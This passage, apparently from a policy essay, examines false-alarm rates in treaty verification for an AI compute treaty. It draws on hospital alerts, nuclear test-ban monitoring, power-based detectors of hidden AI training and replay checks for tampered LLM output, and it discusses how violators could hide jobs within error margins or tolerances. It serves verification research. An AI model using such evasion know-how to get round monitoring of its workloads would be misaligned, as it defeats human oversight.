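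Cecil and colleagues classify 317 of these as multiple alerts, meaning the same trust had another alert for the same condition within 12 months. Excluding all 317 leaves 543 alerts, still more than three times the implied number.

The extra alerts weren't necessarily false. The figure of 16 a year is based on every trust having average mortality in every group. If some trusts provide worse care, the system should produce more alerts, since finding such trusts is its purpose. A faulty error model would also produce more alerts, and the total isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

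The model behind an assumed false-alarm rate may be wrong. Marshall and colleagues found that deaths at hospital trusts vary far more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Setting the right threshold is also complicated. In *Predicting the false alarm rate in multi‐institution mortality monitoring*, Bottle and Aylin (2011) found in simulations that the false-alarm rate often varies non-linearly with the number of patients and their expected mortality. A simulation gives the right rate only if its deaths vary as much as real ones do.

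Investigations offer better evidence than the total. Cecil and colleagues examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts sent to trusts between 2011 and 2013. The regulator closed 50 cases after a first review and asked the trusts to investigate the other 154. The trusts gave these explanations:

| Explanation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems in both care and the coding of records | 55 | 36% |
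| Coding problems only | 22 | 14% |
| No improvement needed | 17 | 11% |
| Unusual mix of patients | 3 | 2% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

The trusts found problems in care in 69% of the investigated cases and coding problems in 50%. They thought poor care might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. The share of correct alerts could therefore be 69% or 25%, depending on whether an alert counts as correct when the investigation finds any problem in care or only when it finds one that might have harmed patients.

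Even the 69% may be weak evidence about the alerts, because nobody carried out the same reviews at trusts without an alert. Reviewers who know that an alert has occurred will look for something to explain it, and most hospitals have something to find. Cecil and colleagues cite an earlier study that found avoidable deaths at every hospital in its sample. They recommend comparing patients' records at trusts with and without alerts. A treaty body could make this comparison more easily than a health regulator by sending inspectors to some randomly chosen sites without telling the inspectors which sites had raised alarms.

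Repeat alerts were, if anything, less informative than single ones. Trusts found problems in care in 52% of cases with multiple alerts and 75% of cases with one. The numbers are small, but Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. A cumulative-sum chart can reach its threshold because mortality is far too high for a short time or slightly too high for a long time. A trust with a small, lasting excess in mortality could therefore trigger repeated alerts without any serious failure in care. A power meter that always reads slightly too high would also trigger repeated alarms, so inspectors shouldn't assume that a site's third alarm is stronger evidence than its first.

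Events after an alert are also hard to interpret. In a companion study, Cecil and colleagues found that risk-adjusted mortality fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, with a drop of 38% in the first month. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues doubt that the hospitals could have improved so much so quickly. Unusually bad periods trigger alerts, and a more ordinary period is likely to follow even if nobody does anything. Similarly, if a data center's power reading returns to normal a month after an alarm, the operator may have stopped a hidden job, or the first reading may have been noise.

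The hospital system's operators learned from experience and withheld 206 of the 860 alerts from trusts, because few deaths were involved, the trust had recently had the same alert, or hospitals had complained about unreliable coding. An inspectorate could likewise suspend a type of check that had proved unreliable, though a state might welcome the suspension because it would make violations easier to hide.

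If the example treaty exceeded its planned number of alarms by the same factor as the hospital system, it would have about 130 a year instead of 24. The inspectorate would then have to tell the parties either that some of them were cheating or that its own error model was wrong, and it couldn't determine which from the total alone.

### Innocent signals that look like violations

A system can also raise false alarms when its instruments work perfectly, because innocent events sometimes resemble violations. The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty includes arrays of infrasound sensors, which record sound too low-pitched for people to hear. The arrays are meant to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the atmosphere. Software combines detections from several arrays into possible events, which analysts then review.

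Arrowsmith (2018) describes *False Alarm Rate of the International Monitoring System Infrasound Network* as the first attempt to measure this network's false-alarm rate, more than twenty years after the treaty opened for signature. When the software requires only two arrays to form an event, it produces tens to hundreds of false events a day, depending on its settings, and even ten a day would add up to 3,650 a year.

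When the software requires detections from at least three arrays, ocean waves become the main cause of false events. Requiring more arrays helps exclude local noise, which rarely affects distant sensors at the same time, but it is less effective against ocean waves because they produce real infrasound that several arrays can record. Better sensors would not remove these false events, since the sensors already measure the sound correctly, so the software or the analysts have to recognise the source.

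Power monitoring of data centers has a similar problem. During AI training, many chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector that looks for this rhythm in five-minute power recordings. They worked with simulated data and set the threshold so that 1% of recordings from data centers running ordinary inference (using a trained model to answer requests) would raise an alarm.

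The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of inference in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues tested three related classifiers, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate, on five workloads that they counted as non-training, and every classifier raised an alarm in at least 97% of recordings. The five included a repeating calculation unrelated to machine learning, inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and a power controller switching up and down. If one of the example treaty's 200 sites always ran such a workload and inspectors checked one recording a month, that site would have about 116 false alarms in ten years instead of 1.2. Two such sites would nearly double the treaty's total.

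Kimpson and colleagues also combined each day's recordings into one test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days with no large training run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is consistent with the target. The calculation of α was therefore sound for the workloads they modelled, but other workloads could still raise false alarms more often.

They also found that an analytic threshold can fail even in a simulation. One of their simpler tests searches many frequencies for a rhythm, and they tried setting its threshold with a Bonferroni correction for the number of independent frequencies. The actual false-alarm rate was 3.6 to 6 times the nominal one. The test statistic varied on a finer scale than they had assumed, so the correction counted too few tests.

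Kimpson and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector on each facility's own recordings from periods without training. This would cover regular workloads that the simulation had missed, but someone would first have to establish that no training took place in those periods. Calibration would also take many recordings. If two of 200 innocent recordings exceed the threshold, Leber and Pibida's method gives 95% confidence only that the real false-alarm rate is below about 3%.

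A classifier tested on real chip measurements had a higher false-alarm rate than the 1% assumed in the simulation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it mistook 3.06% of other work for training. At one classification per site-report, that would be 734 false alarms in ten years. If it classified every 30-second period with the same false-alarm rate, it would raise 88 false alarms a day for each chip.

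Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can adjust the classifier's threshold, so a treaty could choose a lower false-alarm rate and accept more missed training. But their experiments included only 537 runs of inference and other non-training work. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on these runs, the 3/n rule would show only that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.6%, which allows up to 134 false alarms in the example treaty.

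### Replaying AI workloads

Rerunning a declared workload could have a much lower error rate, because a computer that follows the same steps should get the same answer. The practical difficulty has been the rounding differences mentioned earlier. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested when inference results are identical down to the last bit. They were identical, even on different physical chips, when the chip model, software, weight format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) stayed the same.

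The exceptions were a few configurations with weights stored as integers. Cankaya traced them to routines that add partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Modern inference software rarely uses such routines, but some training software does, and Cankaya tested only inference. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a declared training run would replay exactly.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. For one part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. This is strong evidence that the program follows the right steps, but the values aren't 71 million independent trials, because one wrong step would probably have changed many of them at once. Cankaya didn't measure how often honest operators would fail such a check in practice.

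*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports another test, in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a language model 1,000 times with software designed to keep batch size from affecting the output and got identical results every time. If these were independent trials, the 3/n rule would give a rough upper limit of 0.3% on the mismatch rate. That limit would still allow up to 72 false alarms in the example treaty, though the real rate may be far lower.

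Inspectors may also have different chips from the operator. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that makes a model's linear layers, one important type of calculation, give identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips. Cankaya's program can instead imitate chips that the inspectors don't have.

Exact replay removes most of the measurement noise, but it makes the operator's records more important. To repeat a calculation, inspectors need to know the software versions and the batch size at every step. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to version 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while the smaller update from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. If an operator installed the larger update without recording it, every later replay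 from that site would fail. Even occasional mistakes would cause many false alarms. If inspectors replayed 100 jobs for each of the 24,000 site-reports, and one job in 10,000 had a wrong batch size in its record that changed the result, they would get 240 false alarms.

Replay is much less reliable when these conditions aren't fixed. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed harmless responses from four language models as part of a method for detecting tampered output. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens (words or parts of words) differed from the original. Because a response has many tokens, between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one difference. An inspector who treated every differing response as an alarm would constantly accuse honest operators.

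A rule can ignore small differences and still raise too many false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried an existing rule that reacts only to tokens that are very unlikely under the replay, and raised an alarm at the first one. This produced a false alarm in 98% to 100% of harmless streams of 250 responses. The rule's designers hadn't promised any error rate for a whole stream, and the false alarms result from the large number of checks. Each model's 250 responses contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, so even one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would affect nearly every stream.

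The replay method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation for treaty use. *DiFR* compares detection methods at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would give 240 false alarms with one check per site-report. Inspectors would probably want to replay far more than one response a month.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed their own test so that uncertainty about the error rate counts towards the promised limit on false alarms. They check each response for seven kinds of mismatch, from any difference at all to differences that rounding rarely explains. They count how often each kind occurs in 125 harmless responses, then assume the highest rate reasonably compatible with that count. If a mismatch never occurs in the 125 responses, for example, the test assumes that it could occur in up to 5.6% of harmless responses. The test raises an alarm only when there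 is evidence that mismatches have become more common than these cautious rates. The total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, and half of that 1% covers the possibility that the calibration was misleading.

In the experiments, none of the 1,000 harmless streams for each model raised an alarm. These streams reused the same 250 responses in different combinations, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent streams would. The test is also conservative, so a real change has to be larger or last longer before the test detects it.

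The 1% limit holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of requests stay as they were during calibration. Mismatch rates differed so much between the four models that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recommend calibrating each deployment separately, during a period when the server is known to be honest. In the example treaty, that would mean at least 200 calibrations at the start and a new one whenever an operator changed its model or made a significant software update. For each calibration, inspectors would need some other way to know that the operator wasn't already cheating.

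## Second checks, consultation and permitted breaches

An inspectorate can keep most false alarms away from governments by checking again before it reports anything, even if it is unsure of its false-alarm rate. In the example treaty, monthly power checks with an α of 1% raise 240 false alarms in ten years. Suppose that after each alarm, inspectors take a fresh reading with another meter and pursue the case only if that reading also exceeds the 1% threshold. If the two meters' errors are independent, an honest report fails both checks with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which leaves only 2.4 of the 240 false alarms.

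A hidden 0.4-megawatt job usually fails both checks, because each one catches it 95% of the time:

| Rule | False alarms left in ten years | Follow-up checks per year | Detection of a hidden 0.4 MW | Detection of a hidden 0.3 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at 1% | 240 | 0 | 95% | 75% |
| Two checks at 1% each | 2.4 | 24 | 91% | 56% |
| One check at 0.01% | 2.4 | 0 | 61% | 24% |
| Three checks at 1% each | 0.024 | 24 | 87% | 42% |
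| One check at 0.0001% | 0.024 | 0 | 23% | 4% |

Each extra check divides the number of false alarms by 100 but loses only about 5% of the detections of the larger job. With three checks, the chance that any false alarm survives in ten years is about 2.4%. Bonferroni's rule, with a 5% limit for the whole treaty, detected the same job only 27% of the time.

The improvement comes from extra data, which inspectors collect only where they need it. If they put a second meter at every site and averaged the two readings every month, they could catch the 0.4-megawatt job 97% of the time with the same 2.4 false alarms. But that would take 24,000 extra readings over ten years instead of about 240.

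Twenty-four follow-ups a year would still take about 113 field days at the IAEA's average of 4.7 days each, or roughly half of one inspector's working time. Making the first check stricter than the second could halve that time. With an α of 0.5% for the first check and 2% for the second, there are still 2.4 false alarms and detection is 90%, but inspectors make only 12 follow-ups a year.

### When a second check adds little

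These figures depend on the two checks failing independently. If inspectors calibrate both meters against the same reference instrument, and that instrument's error contributes half of the variance, about 13% of the false alarms survive the second check, leaving 31 in ten years instead of 2.4. After the faulty firmware update in the earlier example, a second reading from the same meters would confirm nearly all 160 false alarms. A useful second check therefore needs a different instrument, and preferably a different kind of evidence, such as a chip count.

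A second check also fails if the operator stops the hidden job before the second reading. That reading then has only a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the same as at an honest site, so the two-check rule catches fewer than one such job in 100. If half of all violators stopped in time, the rule would catch 46% of violators overall.

Inspectors therefore have to be careful about closing a case after a normal second reading. Such a reading is good evidence of innocence if the job would still be running, because it is then about 21 times as likely at an honest site as at a cheating one. It is no evidence if the operator had time to stop the job.

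The IAEA takes this into account when it calculates the chance of detecting misuse of a plant, which depends on how often inspectors act and how long the evidence persists. For data centers, a second meter could record continuously into a sealed log that inspectors open only after an alarm. The operator couldn't change last month's readings by stopping the job, and inspectors would still have to examine only about 24 logs a year.

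### Resolving alarms before reporting them

The IAEA takes several steps before it treats a mismatch as evidence against a state. If inspectors find an item that differs from its declared contents, they draw up a follow-up sampling plan and examine more items. They also look into the circumstances of any unusual measurement, because somebody may have recorded it wrongly. The agency's glossary warns against simply discarding such values, because doing so makes the measurements look more consistent than they are. It would also make later thresholds too strict for honest operators.

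Staff assess each open issue by how much it hinders the agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. If an issue might lead to a special inspection, the agency and the state must consult immediately. A special inspection can give the agency access to places and information beyond what the routine rules allow. The agency may carry one out if the state's explanations and routine inspections haven't provided enough information. An internal group evaluates everything the agency knows about the state, and separate committees review the group's findings.

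An operator can't avoid scrutiny by refusing the second check, because the agency lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, along with tampering with its seals or cameras. The agency's rules against disclosing confidential information make it easier for a state to admit an embarrassing mistake.

Consultation can also resolve real breaches. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister (2005) reviews six Soviet violations that the US government later listed. The Soviets had made errors in their declared data, left two missiles at a base and moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty didn't allow it. They corrected the data and, after discussions in the treaty's consultative commission, changed how they moved missiles. Hafemeister,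 who had worked on arms control for the US Senate, considers none of the six militarily significant and attributes most of them to sloppiness. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. Consultation was less successful over the Soviet transfer of missiles to Eastern Europe, which the United States continued to call a probable violation.

Inspectors checking an AI treaty may also need evidence that contains customers' data or trade secrets. One solution is to reveal more only as a case becomes more serious. Suppose a rerun of a declared job gives a different result. The operator could first supply the missing software version or batch size. If the mismatch remained, machines chosen by each side could repeat the job inside the data center and report only "match" or "mismatch". Inspectors would examine the underlying data, still on site, only if those machines also found a mismatch.

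Such a procedure has to end by attributing the alarm to either a technical error or a deliberate act. False alarms will soon destroy the treaty if inspectors treat every software bug as cheating, but a violator can hide cheating by claiming a malfunction if inspectors always accept that explanation. Trials before the treaty takes effect would help inspectors learn which faults are common and what they look like. Inspectors still won't be able to explain every alarm, so the parties need a rule for the unexplained ones.

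### One or two breaches a year

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such a rule for breaches of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. The treaty limits underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

Accounts differ on how the United States and the Soviet Union arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet negotiator at the talks, repeats an American official's story that the US military wanted 600 kilotons and that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first agreed on 200 with the Soviets, then insisted on 150. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow and that Kissinger raised the figure because the Defense Secretary wanted at least 150.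 They think the choice depended more on the US weapons programme than on what seismometers could measure.

A US planning paper in the State Department's published records had warned that, under a threshold, unpredictable seismic signals could lead to "unintended violations" and increase tension, and that intended violations might be hard to prove. But the two governments went on to address a different problem: weapons designers couldn't predict exactly how powerful an explosion would be.

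According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet side raised the idea of an understanding about "mistakes" in the spring of 1974. In June, Kissinger (1974) told US agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* that the United States could accept "no more than two unintended and slight breaches" a year. The US ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, reached an oral understanding with the Soviets that October.

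Iklé (1976), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, complained that he had learned of the arrangement only two months earlier. He called it too loose, predicted difficulties in monitoring compliance, and asked for much tighter criteria and formal Soviet acceptance of them. Another document in the State Department's records proposed that Stoessel confirm the main points with the Soviets and that the US take measures to make its tests less likely to exceed the limit.

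Under the final understanding, which FAS reproduces in full, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. They would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review every breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. The Ford administration included the understanding in the papers it sent to the Senate in July 1976. Neither document defined "slight".

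Such a tolerance determines how close to the limit an honest party can aim. Suppose a country carries out ten large tests a year, and the actual yields vary around the planned yield with a standard deviation of 10%. If it plans every test at 150 kilotons, about five a year will exceed the limit. At 136 kilotons, an average of 1.5 a year will exceed it, in line with the understanding, and at 125 kilotons, about one every four years will.

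These would be real breaches, which even a perfect instrument would record. In a measurement false alarm, the test is within the limit but the other side's estimate is above it. Van der Vink and Paine report that US estimates in 1974 had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. With errors of that size, a test of 140 kilotons has a 42% chance of producing an estimate above 150. Ten such tests a year would produce about four false breaches in addition to any real ones, and the understanding made no allowance for the false ones.

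### The charges against the Soviet Union

Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. The Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests soon reported estimates well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. Van der Vink and Paine write that from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

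The main disagreement was over geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, using a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to past tests. The United States had fitted its formula mainly to explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. Under the Soviet test sites, the rock transmits waves more efficiently, so an explosion of the same size has a higher magnitude. Without a correction, the formula gives too high a yield. The United States had seen this effect in its own LONGSHOT test in Alaska in 1965. The explosion was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

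In 1977, the Air Force centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet tests needed a correction. To avoid underestimating their yields, it recommended only about half the correction estimated from the seismic data. Because magnitude is logarithmic, halving the correction reduces the yield error to its square root. If a Soviet site had the same bias as LONGSHOT, a 3.75-fold overestimate would fall to 1.9-fold, and a permitted 100-kiloton test would appear to be 194 kilotons.

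The panel had reduced the risk of missing a violation by accepting a higher risk of false alarms, as inspectors do when they lower a threshold. But this error was a bias that affected every test at a site in the same direction, so more tests only produced more apparent violations, and a second estimate with the same formula would have confirmed them. Combining three independent types of seismic wave could have reduced the random uncertainty from a factor of 2 to 1.5, but measuring the bias required explosions of known yield at the Soviet sites.

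The treaty had provided for this. Its protocol required each side to provide data on two past explosions in every geologically distinct test area, with yields of at least 15 kilotons and as close to 150 as possible. But the exchange was due only on ratification. Because the United States didn't ratify, the two countries observed the limit for years without the data they needed to check it, and exchanged the data only in 1988.

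Critics of the Soviet Union objected to the correction itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made apparent 300-kiloton explosions count as legal. It also pointed out that most of the suspicious tests came from a single area in Kazakhstan. Illegal testing there could explain that pattern, but so could a bias caused by the area's geology. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failing to account for geology had led to incorrect charges of cheating.

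Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that six US agencies split evenly on whether the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office thought they probably had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. Hafemeister thinks politics influenced the process, because the accusation relieved pressure on the United States to accept a complete test ban.

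Some officials also treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt, so a worse instrument would make the accused look more guilty. In June 1988, the arms control agency's director testified that the United States couldn't yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely.

Reagan wanted a new measuring method, CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests. At the test in Nevada, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation by the United States. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons, using the method that American officials had dismissed as inadequate. The State Department declared that the test had complied.

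The political dispute ended in 1990. President George H. W. Bush's administration stopped calling the violations "likely" and referred only to what "past evidence suggested". The two governments agreed on a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests above 50 kilotons and inspection of those above 35, and the treaty entered into force in December. According to van der Vink and Paine, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons after correction with the best estimate of the bias, but by no more than random error would explain.

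That doesn't prove that every Soviet test was legal. Ifft, deputy head of the US delegation in 1974, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that he still doesn't know whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose. He adds that British seismologists had corrected for the geology more effectively and produced lower estimates, which experts eventually accepted as more accurate. An independent second check therefore existed for much of the dispute, but no procedure obliged the US government to act on it. Ifft concludes that unresolved public accusations severely damage a treaty.

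The treaty might have avoided part of the dispute by limiting what seismometers measure. In June 1974, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) suggested a threshold of seismic magnitude 5.8, along with an annual quota of five tests. A magnitude limit would have made the conversion to kilotons unnecessary, though it would have restricted the Soviets to smaller explosions than the Americans. An AI treaty faces a similar choice between limiting the number of operations in a training run, which inspectors have to infer, and limiting power or chips, which they can measure directly.

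### Hiding inside a tolerance

The obvious objection to a published tolerance is that a violator will use all of it. If a treaty excuses two breaches a year, a state can plan two. The US planning paper of the 1970s predicted similar behavior even without a tolerance, with the Soviets testing right up to the threshold while the United States stayed cautiously below it. A state could also cause harmless faults on purpose, so that inspectors get used to dismissing alarms from its sites.

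Measurement error is an unreliable way to hide a violation because the violator can't choose the error. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has only a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance of appearing to be 600 or more. van der Vink and Paine therefore reject the idea that a country can safely cheat anywhere within the range of uncertainty. But this argument applies only to random errors. If the violator knows that a particular meter always reads 0.2 megawatts too low, it can hide a job of that size every month.

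A rule that tolerates a fixed number of breaches is easier to exploit, because the violator knows exactly how many it can commit. The best defence is to count over more than one period. Suppose an honest state averages one unexplained alarm every two years, and the treaty excuses up to two a year. The honest state has a 1.4% chance of exceeding the limit in any year. A state that deliberately uses its full allowance never exceeds the limit, but after five years it will have had ten unexplained alarms. An honest state has about a 1-in-3,600 chance of having at least ten in that time.

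A second limit of six in five years would stop the violator well before it reached ten. An honest state would have a 1.4% chance of exceeding this limit in each five-year period. Cumulative-sum tests apply the same idea to the size of the readings. The IAEA also tracks trends and running totals of unaccounted-for material, because a state could divert a little each time and rely on measurement error to hide it. US officials came to see looking for such patterns as part of verification in general. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker told the Senate that verification should detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, and also patterns of marginal ones.

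The treaty should also limit the size of the breaches it excuses. If one H100-class chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in training, 100 hidden chips running for a month would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Two such breaches a year would total about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a fifth of what the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow in one training run. Without a size limit, a state could run a 10,000-chip data center for one excused month and perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the draft's limit for a training run. The allowance also has to be set per state rather than per site, because two 100-chip breaches a year at each of 120 sites would total more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

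When two states' records of a nuclear shipment don't match, the IAEA leaves the difference out of its regular statements if it is below about 0.002 of a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb. For plutonium, the limit is about 16 grams. About 500 differences of that size would add up to one significant quantity.

How much a violator gains from a tolerance depends on what it can do with the excused activity. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, considered a ban on tests above one kiloton with an exception for about one test a year of 5 to 15 kilotons. They acknowledged that a country could use these tests to develop weapons instead of checking old ones, but even a modest improvement to an existing warhead usually took about ten tests, so progress would be very slow. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned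 similarly about the 150-kiloton limit. They expected to detect a sustained programme of larger tests and didn't think a single undetected one would bring much military advantage.

AI developers may be harder to restrain in this way. A developer can save the progress of a hidden training run and resume it during the next excused breach, so ten small breaches may be worth as much as one large one. A limit on the total over several years is therefore more important than it was for nuclear tests.

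Random follow-up makes any remaining allowance risky to use. Suppose inspectors choose 20% of excused alarms at random for a full investigation, which would reveal a deliberate breach. A state that cheats six times in five years then has a 74% chance of facing at least one investigation, and a state that cheats ten times has an 89% chance. An honest state would average one investigation in ten years. Inspectors would have to make the choice after the alarm, by a method that neither side can predict or influence. Otherwise, a violator could wait for the months when nobody would investigate.

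### Choosing a bearable number

The parties can use the inspectors' available time to calculate how many raw alarms the inspectorate can follow up. If it reserves 200 field days a year for follow-ups and each takes 4.7 days, it can handle 42. The planned average should be lower, because with an average of 42, alarms would exceed capacity in almost half of all years. With an average of 32, the chance of exceeding it in a given year is less than 5%. For 2,400 checks a year, an average of 32 alarms corresponds to an α of 1.3%.

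This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, so the inspectorate needs a separate plan for shared faults. It also needs spare time for alarms that take longer than usual to resolve, because any that take months will use up the days reserved for new cases.

Alarms that survive the second check matter more politically, because governments will probably hear about them. If each of the two checks has a 1% false-alarm rate, the largest state, with 120 sites, would average 1.4 confirmed false alarms in ten years and have a 76% chance of at least one. A small state with five sites would have a 6% chance. If the largest state's government found this unacceptable, a third independent check would reduce its chance of at least one to 1.4%. The parties could therefore permit dozens of raw alarms a year, a few unexplained ones per decade and almost no false accusations.

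There is little evidence on how many alarms governments will tolerate. The "one or two" in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came from negotiation, and the published US documents on it contain no calculation behind the number. Seismology provides a longer record. *Four decades of progress in seismic identification help verify the CTBT* (Sykes, 2002) reviewed events suspected of being secret nuclear tests. Innovations Report's *Great Progress Made by Seismologists in Identifying Violations of Nuclear Test Ban* gives Sykes's total as 72 since 1960, an average of 1.7 a year worldwide over 42 years.

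This count of suspicious events doesn't show how many a treaty could survive. The nuclear powers were openly testing underground for much of the period, so one more unexplained event mattered less politically than it would under a complete ban. The count also depends on how many seismometers there were and how closely people studied the records.

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that better methods had reduced the number of problem events, those that seismologists can't easily identify as earthquakes or explosions, to fewer than about one a year. The council considered this low enough to make on-site inspections feasible. Bowers and Selby list these inspections as one of four parts of the treaty's verification system, along with the monitoring network, consultation and clarification, and confidence-building measures. The treaty hasn't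 entered into force, so governments have never tested how well these parts work together in a real dispute.

One false alarm can still cause a lot of trouble. On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near Russia's Arctic test site, and American media soon reported that it looked like an explosion. FAS (2000) says the CIA played a major role in the false allegation. Seismologists' first estimates of the location were poor, but data from Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen quickly put the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site. Later work confirmed that it was a small earthquake. Separate evidence, the ratio of two types of seismic wave, also clearly distinguished it from past nuclear tests.

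The 1997 event was one of five in the region between 1986 and 1997 that media reports described as actual or possible Russian tests, and all five were earthquakes. The National Research Council's lessons from the 1997 case were to use all the available data, include stations in different directions from the event and give policymakers a way to receive corrections. An AI treaty could adopt the last of these by requiring the inspectorate to send the eventual explanation to every government that had heard about an alarm.

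No comparable record exists for data centers. Governments could begin one with a trial period in which alarms have no legal consequences. Inspectors would record how many alarms they raise, how long each takes to explain and how many remain unexplained. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's test site before a new protocol made such measurements part of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.
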